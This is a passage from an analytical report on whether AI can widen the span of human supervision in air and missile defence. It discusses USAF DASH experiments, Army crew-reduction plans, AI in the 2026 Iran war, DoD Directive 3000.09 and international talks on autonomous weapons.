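Rare mistakes are especially difficult to study. If software misidentifies one track in 1,000 and a person takes ten seconds to check each track, an experimenter needs about 28 hours of continuous checking to observe ten mistakes. Making the software fail more often takes much less time, but participants who see a mistake every few minutes learn to look for the next one. They may therefore catch a larger share of mistakes than operators in a unit whose software almost never fails.

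Dunlap's operators stopped checking proposals that were only "usually correct", so the laboratory findings could understate how careless a crew becomes with a very reliable system.

Newer work has not removed these limits. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real operations. The U.S. Air Force tried several AI tools for battle management in a May 2026 experiment, and the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message (DefenseScoop, 2026). Like Dunlap's operators, people using such tools have to notice the occasional wrong answer among many good ones, and a fluent explanation could make a wrong answer more convincing.

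The older results are therefore still relevant to AI, since they are mostly about the people doing the checking. The specific limits, such as four drones or 12 missiles, are less likely to carry over, because they depended on what the software of the time left for the operator to do. Better software could raise those limits, but it could also let one person approve far more actions than anyone could check. Human approval would then provide less protection even though the measured span had grown.

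*Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles* (2014) had two-person teams perform a simulated air defence task at two levels of workload, with an automated aid that had three levels of reliability. Researchers could build a more useful experiment on this outline by having qualified crews of different sizes perform a similar task with a current AI aid over full-length watches. They would need to count the friendly aircraft the crews engaged and the real threats they let through, as well as how many tracks each person handled.

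## What AI trials and wartime use have shown

Since 2025 the U.S. Air Force has tested AI tools with serving battle managers, and some AI has entered operational use in the 2026 war with Iran. Most published results concern how fast a machine can answer. Whether a faster answer lets one person oversee more depends on which part of the work the machine takes over.

### What AI could add to fixed rules

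Fixed rules identify an aircraft well when one piece of evidence is nearly conclusive, such as a correct transponder reply. A small drone may leave only weak evidence, such as a faint radar return, a noise on a microphone or a few pixels on a camera. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five objects leaving such evidence is a drone and the rest are birds, and that each of three sensors is three times as likely to react to a drone as to a bird. A reaction from one sensor raises the chance of a drone from 20% to 43%, and reactions from all three raise it to 87%. Ordinary software can do this calculation too, but someone has to supply the factor of three, which changes with the weather, the terrain and the type of drone, whereas a learned classifier estimates it from examples.

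The sum is only right if the sensors' errors are independent. Wind can disturb a microphone and shake a camera at the same time, and the software's confidence will then be too high. Still, better identification can widen supervisory span, because it leaves a person fewer tracks to investigate.

AI could also group tracks into raids. If 24 drones came from three launch sites, an operator could judge three groups instead of 24 separate tracks. At 20 seconds a judgement, that would take one minute instead of eight. Fixed rules can group tracks by distance, speed and heading, but AI might pick up patterns that nobody has written down, such as decoys that fly a certain way ahead of missiles. Grouping could greatly increase an operator's span, but it could also lead to a grave mistake if an airliner strayed into the raid and was given the same label as the rest of the group.

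Fixed-rule software for assigning weapons can already score every possible pairing of interceptor and target. AI might assign them better where guns, jammers, fighters and missiles defend the same area and the crew has to save interceptors for later waves. But if the crew must still approve each pairing, better assignments add little to its span of control.

Using AI to draft courses of action also mostly saves time. A course of action is an outline plan of which units do what, in which order and by which route. A staff that gets a draft in seconds can start sooner, but a battery's operators will have just as many tracks to judge when the missiles arrive. The staff could handle more missions at once if checking a draft takes much less time than writing one.

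Finally, software can select what to show the operator. Most of the standard crews in the Navy's test missed the change in track 132's movement, and they would have had a better chance of noticing it if software had moved that track to the top of the screen. An operator who doesn't have to search the display can cover more sky. The danger is that a track the software never brings forward gets no human attention, which in effect leaves the decision about it to the software.

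### Three sprints in 2025

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of experiments in Las Vegas. The participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, not missile crews. In each two-week sprint, programmers from several companies and the Air Force's battle laboratory write software for one step of the battle managers' work, and the battle managers try it on simulated problems.

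Deb Henley, of an Air Force public affairs office, wrote the official accounts. DASH 1, in April 2025, was about deciding which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, whether a target or people in need of rescue. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes five programming teams working with American and Canadian battle managers. DASH 2, that summer, was about choosing the best available weapon for an identified target, the task closest to an air defence engagement. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that seven teams took part. In DASH 3, in September, another seven teams were asked for whole courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that British operators joined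 the American and Canadian ones.

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that leads the series, gave a less polished account of DASH 2. He told reporters how fast people and the software worked, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes his warning that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

| Sprint | People without the tools | Results with the tools | Errors | Source |
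|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1: possible actions | Baseline for comparison | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions | "On par" with people | Henley |
| DASH 2: weapon for each target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accuracy on par with people; some options not viable | Henley; Breaking Defense |
| DASH 3: courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool | No "hallucinations" observed | Henley |

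### How much faster, and at what?

Accounts differ on how much faster the software was in DASH 2. According to Claude's figures, it was 120 times faster at producing a set of options, or 400 times faster per option. Col. John Ohlund, the head of the team, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. These figures may measure different things, but the accounts don't explain the difference.

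For span, the seven-fold figure from DASH 1 is more useful than the other figures because it is based on how long people and software together took to reach a decision. The others mostly describe how long the software took to produce something for a person to read. DASH 1 also shows that a faster decision need not widen span by the same factor. The software answered only a little over twice as many problems as the people had answered alone, perhaps because the scenario ran out of problems. Even that increase may overstate the gain in span, because it counts the software's answers and the crew may not have reviewed them all.

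Software with the same error rate as people also makes more errors in total if it makes more decisions. If people make ten decisions and get one wrong, software that makes 20 at the same error rate will get two wrong. A crew using the software would have to catch the extra error to keep the total at one.

The tools in DASH 2 produced far more solutions than anyone could check. According to Henley, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At three seconds each, a person would need 15 minutes to look through one problem's solutions, nearly as long as the operators took to write their own. In practice the software would have to rank the solutions and show only the best few. The ranking would then determine most of the decision, and the operator would judge only a shortlist.

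The mistakes were also hard to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives an example in which the software proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The weapon and target are both real, so to catch the mistake an operator has to know about the sensor and think of the clouds. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. Henley reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That's encouraging, but nobody reran the sprint with the change.

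The order of the runs is another problem in DASH 1. The battle managers worked without the tools first and then used them on similar scenarios, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Half the crews should have started with the tools. In DASH 2, according to The War Zone, teams without AI competed against teams with it, which is a better design if the teams were equally good.

### The best tool against ordinary people

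The contrast between 97% and 48% in DASH 3 is the most striking result of the series and needs the most careful interpretation, because it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The best crew might have done much better than 48%, and the average tool worse than 97%.

Ohlund supplied most of the other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). He had chosen problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange radio signal, and gave them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and under pressure the people, unlike the software, forgot or misremembered parts of them. However, the company behind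 the 97% tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a real operation, somebody would have to do that work as the information arrived, so any estimate of how many people the tool saves should take that work into account.

DASH 3 also cannot show whether the tools had learned to account for sensors that fail in bad weather. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, as closed airfields or delays. This tested only whether a plan could adapt to such disruptions.

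Despite these problems, a tool that can accurately recall 20 pages helps a staff under pressure. Fixed rules don't provide this when the pages change for every operation. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A planning staff can use such a tool because the staff can correct or discard a bad draft. An air defence crew that approves a bad shot can sometimes abort the missile in flight, but it has only seconds to do so.

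Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that people can carry out. The sprints compared AI with people who had no machine assistance, so they are fairly good evidence for the RUSI guide's prediction about work that staffs still do by hand. They don't show whether AI would add anything to Patriot or Aegis, which already use fixed rules to automate much of the work.

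### Who measured the results

The Air Force measured its own experiments. During DASH 2, the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork. Those are the right things to study, and the wing's researchers did not build the companies' tools, but the laboratory was a partner in the series. Henley's accounts include no workload figures. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of DASH 2, but Ohlund supplied the numbers in the article.

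None of these accounts describes crews of different sizes solving the same problems, or gives the number of people the tools could replace. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the Las Vegas laboratory, said the laboratory sets a baseline for the "human-machine teaming ratio", but he gave no value for the ratio.

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human is "on the loop" when the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and the human makes the final decisions. In air defence terms, that person is still *in* the loop, so his usage can mislead readers from that field. When the Air Force talks about moving people onto the loop, it may mean that they will choose from a machine's ranked recommendations rather than only being able to veto its actions.

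### Three tools in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force combined several steps in an event called MASH, the "multi" version of DASH. Six companies and the laboratory's own engineers built tools for three functions: identifying and categorising what was out there, matching the available forces to it, and drafting courses of action. Each simulation used three tools from different teams, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

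Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager who took part, came close to describing a gain in span. He said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could finish five or six in that time with the tool. If the extra taskings were as good as the first, the same team had widened its span about fivefold. But this is one officer's impression, he gave no count of mistakes, and a week's practice may explain some of the gain.

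Mistakes matter more when tools are used in sequence. If each of the three tools gives a sound answer 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three answers will be sound only 73% of the time. With tools as good as the best one in DASH 3, at 97%, the figure is 91%. Having a person check the result after each step can catch some errors, but it takes up some of the time the tools saved. If the person checks only the final plan, they may not notice that the first tool put the target in the wrong category, because the plan can still make sense for that category.

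Henley's official account, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), quotes Ohlund calling the event a critical step towards faster engagements. He told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way. Another sprint followed, which the Air Force announced in September 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that researchers again compared runs with and without the companies' tools. It quotes Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part, as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions workload data behind her conclusions. Henley's account includes no speeds, error rates or crew sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much attention the tools freed, or whether the operators could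 have used it to supervise anything else.

### The Army wants smaller crews

The U.S. Army has been more explicit about reducing the number of people. Maj. Gen. Frank Lozano, then in charge of buying its missiles, said in October 2025 that AI-enabled fire control and "even minimal manning in some of these engagement operations centers" would be key to winning future fights. He wanted fewer operators, each with less mental work, according to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025). That August, Lt. Gen. Sean Gainey, head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, had spoken of using AI in battle management "to reduce cognitive load" and of "leaner" formations, according to The Washington Times (2025).

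Lozano had explained how the Army would go about it in Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). (Golden Dome is President Trump's planned missile defence of the United States.) The Army would list every function that people perform at the terminals of an IBCS fire control centre and at the launchers. It would then identify the data behind each decision, write down how to get from the data to the decision, and program AI to do it. At certain points the software would have to detect that it lacked the authority to decide and return the decision to a person.

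This is a sensible way to find out which work could be removed, but it also leads towards Hawley's "dangerous middle ground". Defense One identified the same "hitch": people who have left the watching to AI need to catch up on what has happened before they can decide. Catching up is human work too. If a decision returns to the operator with 30 seconds left and the operator needs 20 to understand the situation, ten remain in which to judge.

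It's also unclear how much smaller an engagement centre's crew can get. After the 2003 shoot-downs, two people already seemed too few for a Patriot battalion post. An AI that let one person do the job would double the batteries per operator, but it would also remove the only other person in the van who might question an order.

Most of the possible reductions in personnel are at the launchers. Lozano said that a launcher typically has a crew of at least two or three soldiers. At that rate, the 48 launchers of a six-battery Patriot battalion would need 96 to 144 people, compared with two at the battalion's consoles. He proposed reducing launcher crews at fixed sites by putting missiles in containers or in the ground, testing them remotely and sending someone to check them every couple of weeks. Remote control and simpler maintenance could achieve much of that reduction without AI, so a smaller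 air defence force would not by itself show that AI had widened anyone's supervisory span.

Defense One paraphrased Lozano as saying that language models were not yet ready to reason spatially, follow a situation in real time and give a soldier a plan to act on. The Army would "continue to wait for technology to completely catch up", he said. Yet Ohlund claimed that tools in DASH 3, only weeks earlier, had taken under a minute to produce plans that accounted for routes, fuel and risk. The two claims are compatible, because the DASH tools worked on prepared data in a simulation and some may have relied on conventional route-planning software instead of a language model. Models have also improved since October 2025, so Lozano's remark is a poor guide to what the best ones can do a year later.

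By July 2026 Lozano was a lieutenant general with a larger portfolio. He required companies offering him AI fire control to first connect their product to the Army's systems in a laboratory at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama and show that it could exchange data with them. In CSIS's *Strategic Landpower Dialogue* (2026), he explained that supposedly compatible equipment had failed to work together in war zones, and his engineers had to rewrite software there while the soldiers waited. The test is worthwhile, since AI that combines data from weak sensors is useless if it can't read that data. Passing it shows that the software can receive a track, but a different test is needed to show whether a crew can tell when the software has misjudged that track.

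### AI in the war with Iran

Israel's use of AI in air defence during the 2026 war is fairly well described, but only for warnings to civilians, not for weapons. Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* reports that the warning system uses data on about 60,000 flight paths of missiles and drones launched towards Israel since October 2023, including where each one landed. During an attack, the system predicts where the missiles will come down and recommends to the Home Front Command, which protects civilians, whom to warn and when. Fixed rules can calculate where an undisturbed ballistic missile will land, but learning from thousands of earlier flights might improve the prediction for missiles that break up or drift.

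Ynet says that alerts came earlier and were far more precise than in the first war with Iran, eight months before. Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defences, says that the system "constantly learns and improves". There is no published count of false alerts or missed impacts to check these claims against. Better radar coverage could also explain some of the reported improvement.

Accurate predictions could widen a crew's span. If the operators know that ten of 30 missiles will land in empty desert, they can ignore those ten and spend 50% more time on each of the others. But Ynet describes recommendations about sirens, and an unnecessary siren does much less harm than an interceptor fired at a friendly aircraft. The newspaper's other example is an Elbit system on a drone that watches up to 80 square kilometres and can detect preparations for a launch, which might give defenders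 more time. The praise for its results comes from an Elbit executive.

Reports from the Gulf cover weapons more than software. The National's *Iran's 'fire and revenge' attacks falter against Gulf air defences* (2026) describes a layered defence, with fighters on the outside, then long-range interceptors, then machine guns and jammers close in. It does not attribute any of this to AI. It also states that a Kuwaiti pilot reportedly shot down the three American F-15s lost in March. If so, that incident is not evidence about ground crews.

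*Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reports that by July, Iran was combining attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles while the United States ran short of interceptors. A wider span of control doesn't help a crew that has run out of interceptors. AI could still help save them, for instance by assigning cheap weapons to drones and keeping the expensive ones for missiles, but the RUSI guide predicts a different benefit.

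Ukraine has had more practice against drones than any Gulf state. The National reports that Russia fired 55,000 one-way attack drones at Ukraine in a year, and that the Sting, a $2,100 Ukrainian interceptor drone, destroyed 3,000 of them. It does not say whether AI guides the Sting or helps operators choose its targets. Ukraine's engagement records would be much more useful than the Gulf's for detecting any effect of AI on crews, because they cover so many similar attacks.

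The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* credits AI with speeding up the "kill chain" and warns that analysts must know when to question its recommendations. Faster American strikes are not evidence of how many incoming missiles a crew can handle, but the warning applies to missile defence as well.

### Testing for a wider safe span

A trial with crews of different sizes could settle much of this if each crew faced equivalent raids with today's fixed-rule software and with AI added, in random order. Each crew would need to use both versions because, even if three people with AI did as well as five without it, three people with the old software might have done just as well. The Air Force's sprints had the right kind of participants for such a trial, and their researchers already collect workload data, but they would need to use missile crews and air defence software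 instead.

The raids should include real threats, decoys, returning friendly fighters and an airliner off its route. In some raids, the testers should also introduce problems without telling the crew. They could cut the data link, make the transponder equipment fail as it did on *Gettysburg*, or add a type of drone that is new to the AI. A crew of two may perform as well as a crew of five until the link fails, and a commander needs to know that before reducing the crew.

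Measuring how often crews engage wrongly, and how often they rightly or wrongly stop a shot, takes many raids. If a crew faces n friendly aircraft and shoots at none of them, that shows with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 friendly aircraft without a mistake. With 20 in each raid, that is 150 raids for every combination of crew size and software, and more if mistakes tend to cluster within raids. A standard of one in 100 would take only 15 raids, but most pilots would probably consider that error rate too high.

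The Army would also have to decide beforehand how many errors it will accept. Otherwise, if the smaller crew made a few more mistakes, the Army could call the difference reasonable because it had already planned to cut the posts.

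## Which decisions commanders may delegate to machines

Commanders can decide many things before a raid begins, including what error rate is acceptable, what to defend, what counts as hostile, who may order fire, and which targets a weapon may engage without further approval. During the raid, a crew or a computer applies those decisions to particular tracks. People often disagree about autonomous weapons because they disagree about whether decisions made in advance are enough, or whether a person must also judge each shot.

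### What a commander can decide in advance

Rules of engagement set out when a unit may use force. Identification criteria turn those rules into tests a crew can apply to a track, such as which combination of route, height, speed and transponder reply makes it hostile. A list of defended areas narrows the job further, because a battery protecting a port can ignore a missile heading for open water. Engagement authority determines who may order a unit to fire, and the weapons control status sets how much the unit may do without a specific order.

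Suppose an aircraft does not answer the transponder signal and is off the agreed routes, but has done nothing threatening. A battery may fire at it under "weapons free", but under "weapons tight" only if the criteria classify such aircraft as hostile. A commander who keeps the status at "tight" but rewrites the criteria to classify every silent, off-route aircraft as hostile has given almost the same permission as "free", although the status looks more cautious.

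Commanders can also set different statuses for different kinds of target. A battery might be at weapons free for ballistic missiles, weapons tight for drones and weapons hold for crewed aircraft, and these statuses might apply only within a certain area or until a certain hour. Each of these decisions covers a class of threats, and none requires a computer. For example, a gun crew can be ordered to fire at anything that crosses the coast before dawn.

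Software can also apply such a rule, as Aegis does, but it will apply the rule even where a soldier would notice that it doesn't fit the case. With a fixed rule, the commander can at least see where the class ends. If a learned classifier decides what counts as an attack drone, the commander knows the limits of the class only from test results. A class is therefore harder to authorise responsibly with AI than with fixed rules, unless the tests resemble battle conditions.

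### One raid under three arrangements

The earlier raid had 30 tracks in 300 seconds and one operator who needs 20 seconds to judge a track properly. Suppose 24 of the tracks are ballistic missiles and six are aircraft, including a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

An operator who must approve every shot has time to judge 15 tracks. Even if all 15 are missiles, nobody will have fired at nine more missiles. The friendly jet is safe only because the operator runs out of time before reaching it.

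If the system fires unless the operator stops it, it engages all 24 missiles. The operator can still judge only 15 tracks, and if they are picked at random, there is an even chance that the operator never looks at the friendly jet. Judging the six aircraft first would help, since that takes only 120 seconds. But the operator would then be relying on the software to tell aircraft from missiles correctly.

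Under the third arrangement, the commander authorises automatic fire at ballistic missiles in advance but requires approval to fire at aircraft. The operator spends 120 seconds on the aircraft, which leaves 180 seconds to check the missiles for anything odd, or 7.5 seconds each. The jet is in danger only if the software misclassifies it as a ballistic missile. Patriot made a similar error with the Tornado in 2003.

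| Arrangement | Tracks that need a full judgement | If the operator does nothing | Likeliest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each shot | 30 | No shot | A real missile gets through |
| Veto by exception | 30 | The system fires | It hits something nobody looked at |
| Authorise a class beforehand | 6 | The system fires at the class and holds fire on the rest | It hits something wrongly placed in the class |

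Authorising a class of targets works well here because ballistic missiles are easy to describe in advance. If the raid consisted of slow drones in a sky full of helicopters and light aircraft, a careful commander could authorise much less, and the operator would again have to approve or veto most shots.

### What the American directive permits

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

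The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. An autonomous weapon is also "operator-supervised" if its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

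A general class, such as one model of aircraft, does not count as a specific target group. An operator who approves fire at 24 drones that software has grouped into one raid is therefore using the weapon semi-autonomously, while a commander who authorises automatic fire at every drone of that type is using it autonomously. This distinction seems sensible because the operator knows roughly how many objects the weapon will attack and where they are. But if the software makes the group too broad, the operator's approval may be little more specific than the commander's.

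Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The directive exempts much of air defence from this review by excluding operator-supervised systems that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", even if the weapon is elsewhere on a network. It doesn't give reasons, but they are presumably the ones that led air defenders to accept automatic fire.

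The exemption covers only "local defense", and a shield over the whole United States seems unlikely to qualify. If Golden Dome had a mode that selected and engaged targets by itself, that mode might need the senior review. The exemption is also limited to "materiel targets", which plainly include missiles and drones. It is less clear whether the term covers crewed aircraft, and the directive leaves the definition to another document.

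The directive treats fixed rules and AI alike for this purpose. If the Army replaced the identification rules in an exempt defence system with a learned classifier, it would need to run new tests but would not need senior review, as long as the intended use stayed the same. However, the precedents for the exemption are largely systems whose rules an officer could read.

Exempt systems must still undergo realistic testing and a legal review, and the services must certify that operators have the necessary training. The display must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. The director whose order to ready the launchers led to a missile being fired in 2003 did not understand this clearly enough. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use an exempt system outside its exemption, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior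 review when the military need is urgent.

### An overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by late November. The January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed as the latest in March, remains the best guide to the policy.

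The Pentagon's doctrine on how the services choose targets, revised in April 2026 but not published, gives some idea of where policy may be heading. Bloomberg saw the text and reported, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the doctrine forecasts a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

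A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. But the official's assurance covers AI, and weapons can fire automatically without AI. The Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range, has long fired at incoming objects without human approval.

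CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the revised directive should cover the software that assigns targets as well as the weapon that hits them. They point out that the directive already defines autonomy by what a system does, and that software which fuses sensor data and picks targets can perform the functions in that definition. This matters for air defence because a network such as IBCS can pair any radar with any launcher, so the choice of target may happen in software that belongs to no single battery.

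Bondar and Mande's definition may be too broad. It would cover any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include planning aids that only draft options for a staff. Reviewers with too many systems to examine would give each one less attention. They want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, however, and think a better definition would help it do so.

Congress may turn part of the policy into law, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the Senate's work on this in 2026. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and to share details of its AI safety tests. The bill would not define the required human judgement, so the main ambiguity in the directive would remain.

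Suppliers have tried to set limits too. Anthropic, an AI company, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions". The June memorandum then directed agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. The government evidently wants its own commanders and officials, not its suppliers, to decide what to delegate.

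### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It allows this to mean either supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so all three arrangements in the example could satisfy it. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, but do not specify when in an engagement a person must decide.

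International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A commander who authorises a machine to engage a class of targets must make those judgements in advance for everything that might fall into the class, including an airliner off its route.

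No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's November 2026 review conference in Geneva, three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

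The conference ended early on 21 November without a binding treaty. Government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The convention's 128 members decide by consensus. Nearly 100 nations wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

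Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross described the outcome as a missed opportunity and cited an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

Even the treaty that the Red Cross wants would probably not ban a defence that shoots only at missiles. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the others. Most automated air defences would presumably be restricted, and the experts would have to decide how much control a supervising crew must have. AI could bring a system closer to prohibition if nobody could predict well enough what it would fire at.

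### Can judgement before the raid be enough?

Lt. Gen. Sean Gainey, the Army's missile defence commander, is often associated with the case for less human involvement. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* reports that in August 2025 he called for defences accurate and trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles "without having to involve a human", but that phrase is the reporter's. Gainey himself said he wanted software to identify the threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor". Selecting an interceptor is weapon assignment, and a person could still authorise the shot.

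Gainey added that "we will push the boundaries on that, because we have to", since he expected drone swarms to soon be large enough to overwhelm current defences. If he is right, approving each shot will let some drones through. That risk doesn't make the software reliable enough to fire without approval, and Gainey made trustworthiness a condition. He also thought adding sensors, intelligence and people was more important than depending on autonomy alone, which fits poorly with the Army's hopes for smaller crews.

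The plans for Golden Dome leave a role for people. Under the approach that Lozano described in 2025, software would pass to a person any decision it lacked the authority to make. Somebody must first decide what authority the software has, so this is another way of authorising some classes of target beforehand and withholding authority for others.

Bode and Watts think that air defence has already gone too far. They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. In some engagements, the system is too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate. And as machines have taken over more tasks, "human control" has come to refer to less. They argue that this practice also creates a norm. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, and as the automated ones spread, a passive operator comes to seem appropriate without any government having to defend the idea. Diplomats could then agree to require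 "meaningful human control" when the accepted meaning of the term is already what Patriot crews do now.

The American exemption gives this argument some support, because it treats automatic fire under supervision as an ordinary part of air defence. The evidence that control has become meaningless is more limited. Bode and Watts studied four systems in depth, all of which had shot down the wrong aircraft, and such cases can show that supervision failed but not how often it works. Bode and Watts also limit their claim to "some situations" and specific targeting decisions, so they do not show that the operator's role is always a formality.

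Others would reply that the commander who authorised the class was exercising control. The directive allows this view, since senior reviewers look for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes" of a weapon as well as at the console. A good argument for it is that a staff that spends an afternoon on a rule can consult lawyers, flight schedules and test results, while an operator with ten seconds for each veto cannot.

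Bode and Watts hold that control at the point of use is decisive and that control at earlier stages, such as research and development, cannot replace it. But a commander's authorisation comes between development and use. A commander who sets a rule this morning can know a lot about today's friendly flights, which a programmer years earlier could not. The rule can still go out of date within hours if plans change, as they did on the night *Gettysburg* fired on American jets. An authorisation given beforehand should therefore expire after a fixed time, and somebody on watch should be responsible for revising it when the situation changes.

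Judgement beforehand also takes staff and time, and the Pentagon has been short of staff and is trying to save time. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 measures in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. A separate panel reviews autonomous weapons, but the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan.

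In a memo of 28 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called for legal reviews of counter-drone equipment to be completed within ten days of receipt of the necessary information, and for interim approvals where tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The memo, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, does not change the rules on using the equipment. Shorter reviews may be justified, since troops without a defence are also at risk, but they weaken the argument that careful work beforehand can replace a decision during a raid.

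### When does a veto count as control?

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control besides the ability to abort. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of trusting it too much. This takes time, so a practical test of a veto should examine how much time the operator has, what the screen shows and whether the operator can actually stop the shot.

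Suppose, with invented numbers, that the screen shows a planned shot eight seconds before launch, the interceptor flies for 25 seconds, and the abort command works until five seconds before impact. The operator has 28 seconds to decide whether to abort, enough for one 20-second judgement. If the system launches at four targets together, the operator would need 80 seconds to judge them all properly and can judge only one in time. The abort command therefore gives the operator control over a single shot but very little over a salvo.

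The American exemption applies to operator-supervised systems, whose operators must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. But it exists for saturation attacks, when operators are least able to do that. That definition refers to how engineers designed the system, so a defence could meet it even if the crew later faces more shots at once than the designers assumed.

Having time to decide helps little if the screen shows only the software's conclusion. An operator who sees only the words "hostile missile" can only agree or guess. To find a mistake, the operator needs information that could contradict the label, such as the flight path, another unit's radar or a list of friendly aircraft still in the air. The operator also needs to know when equipment is faulty. On *Gettysburg*, the watch treated the lack of a transponder signal as much stronger evidence than it was.

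To stop a shot, an operator needs the authority to do so as well as a working button. In Missile Master, everyone in the room knew that stopping a shot was the friendly protector's job. An operator who must first ask a superior may lose the few seconds available. One who expects punishment for letting a real missile through, but not for a mistaken shot that the system recommended, has a strong reason to let the shot proceed.

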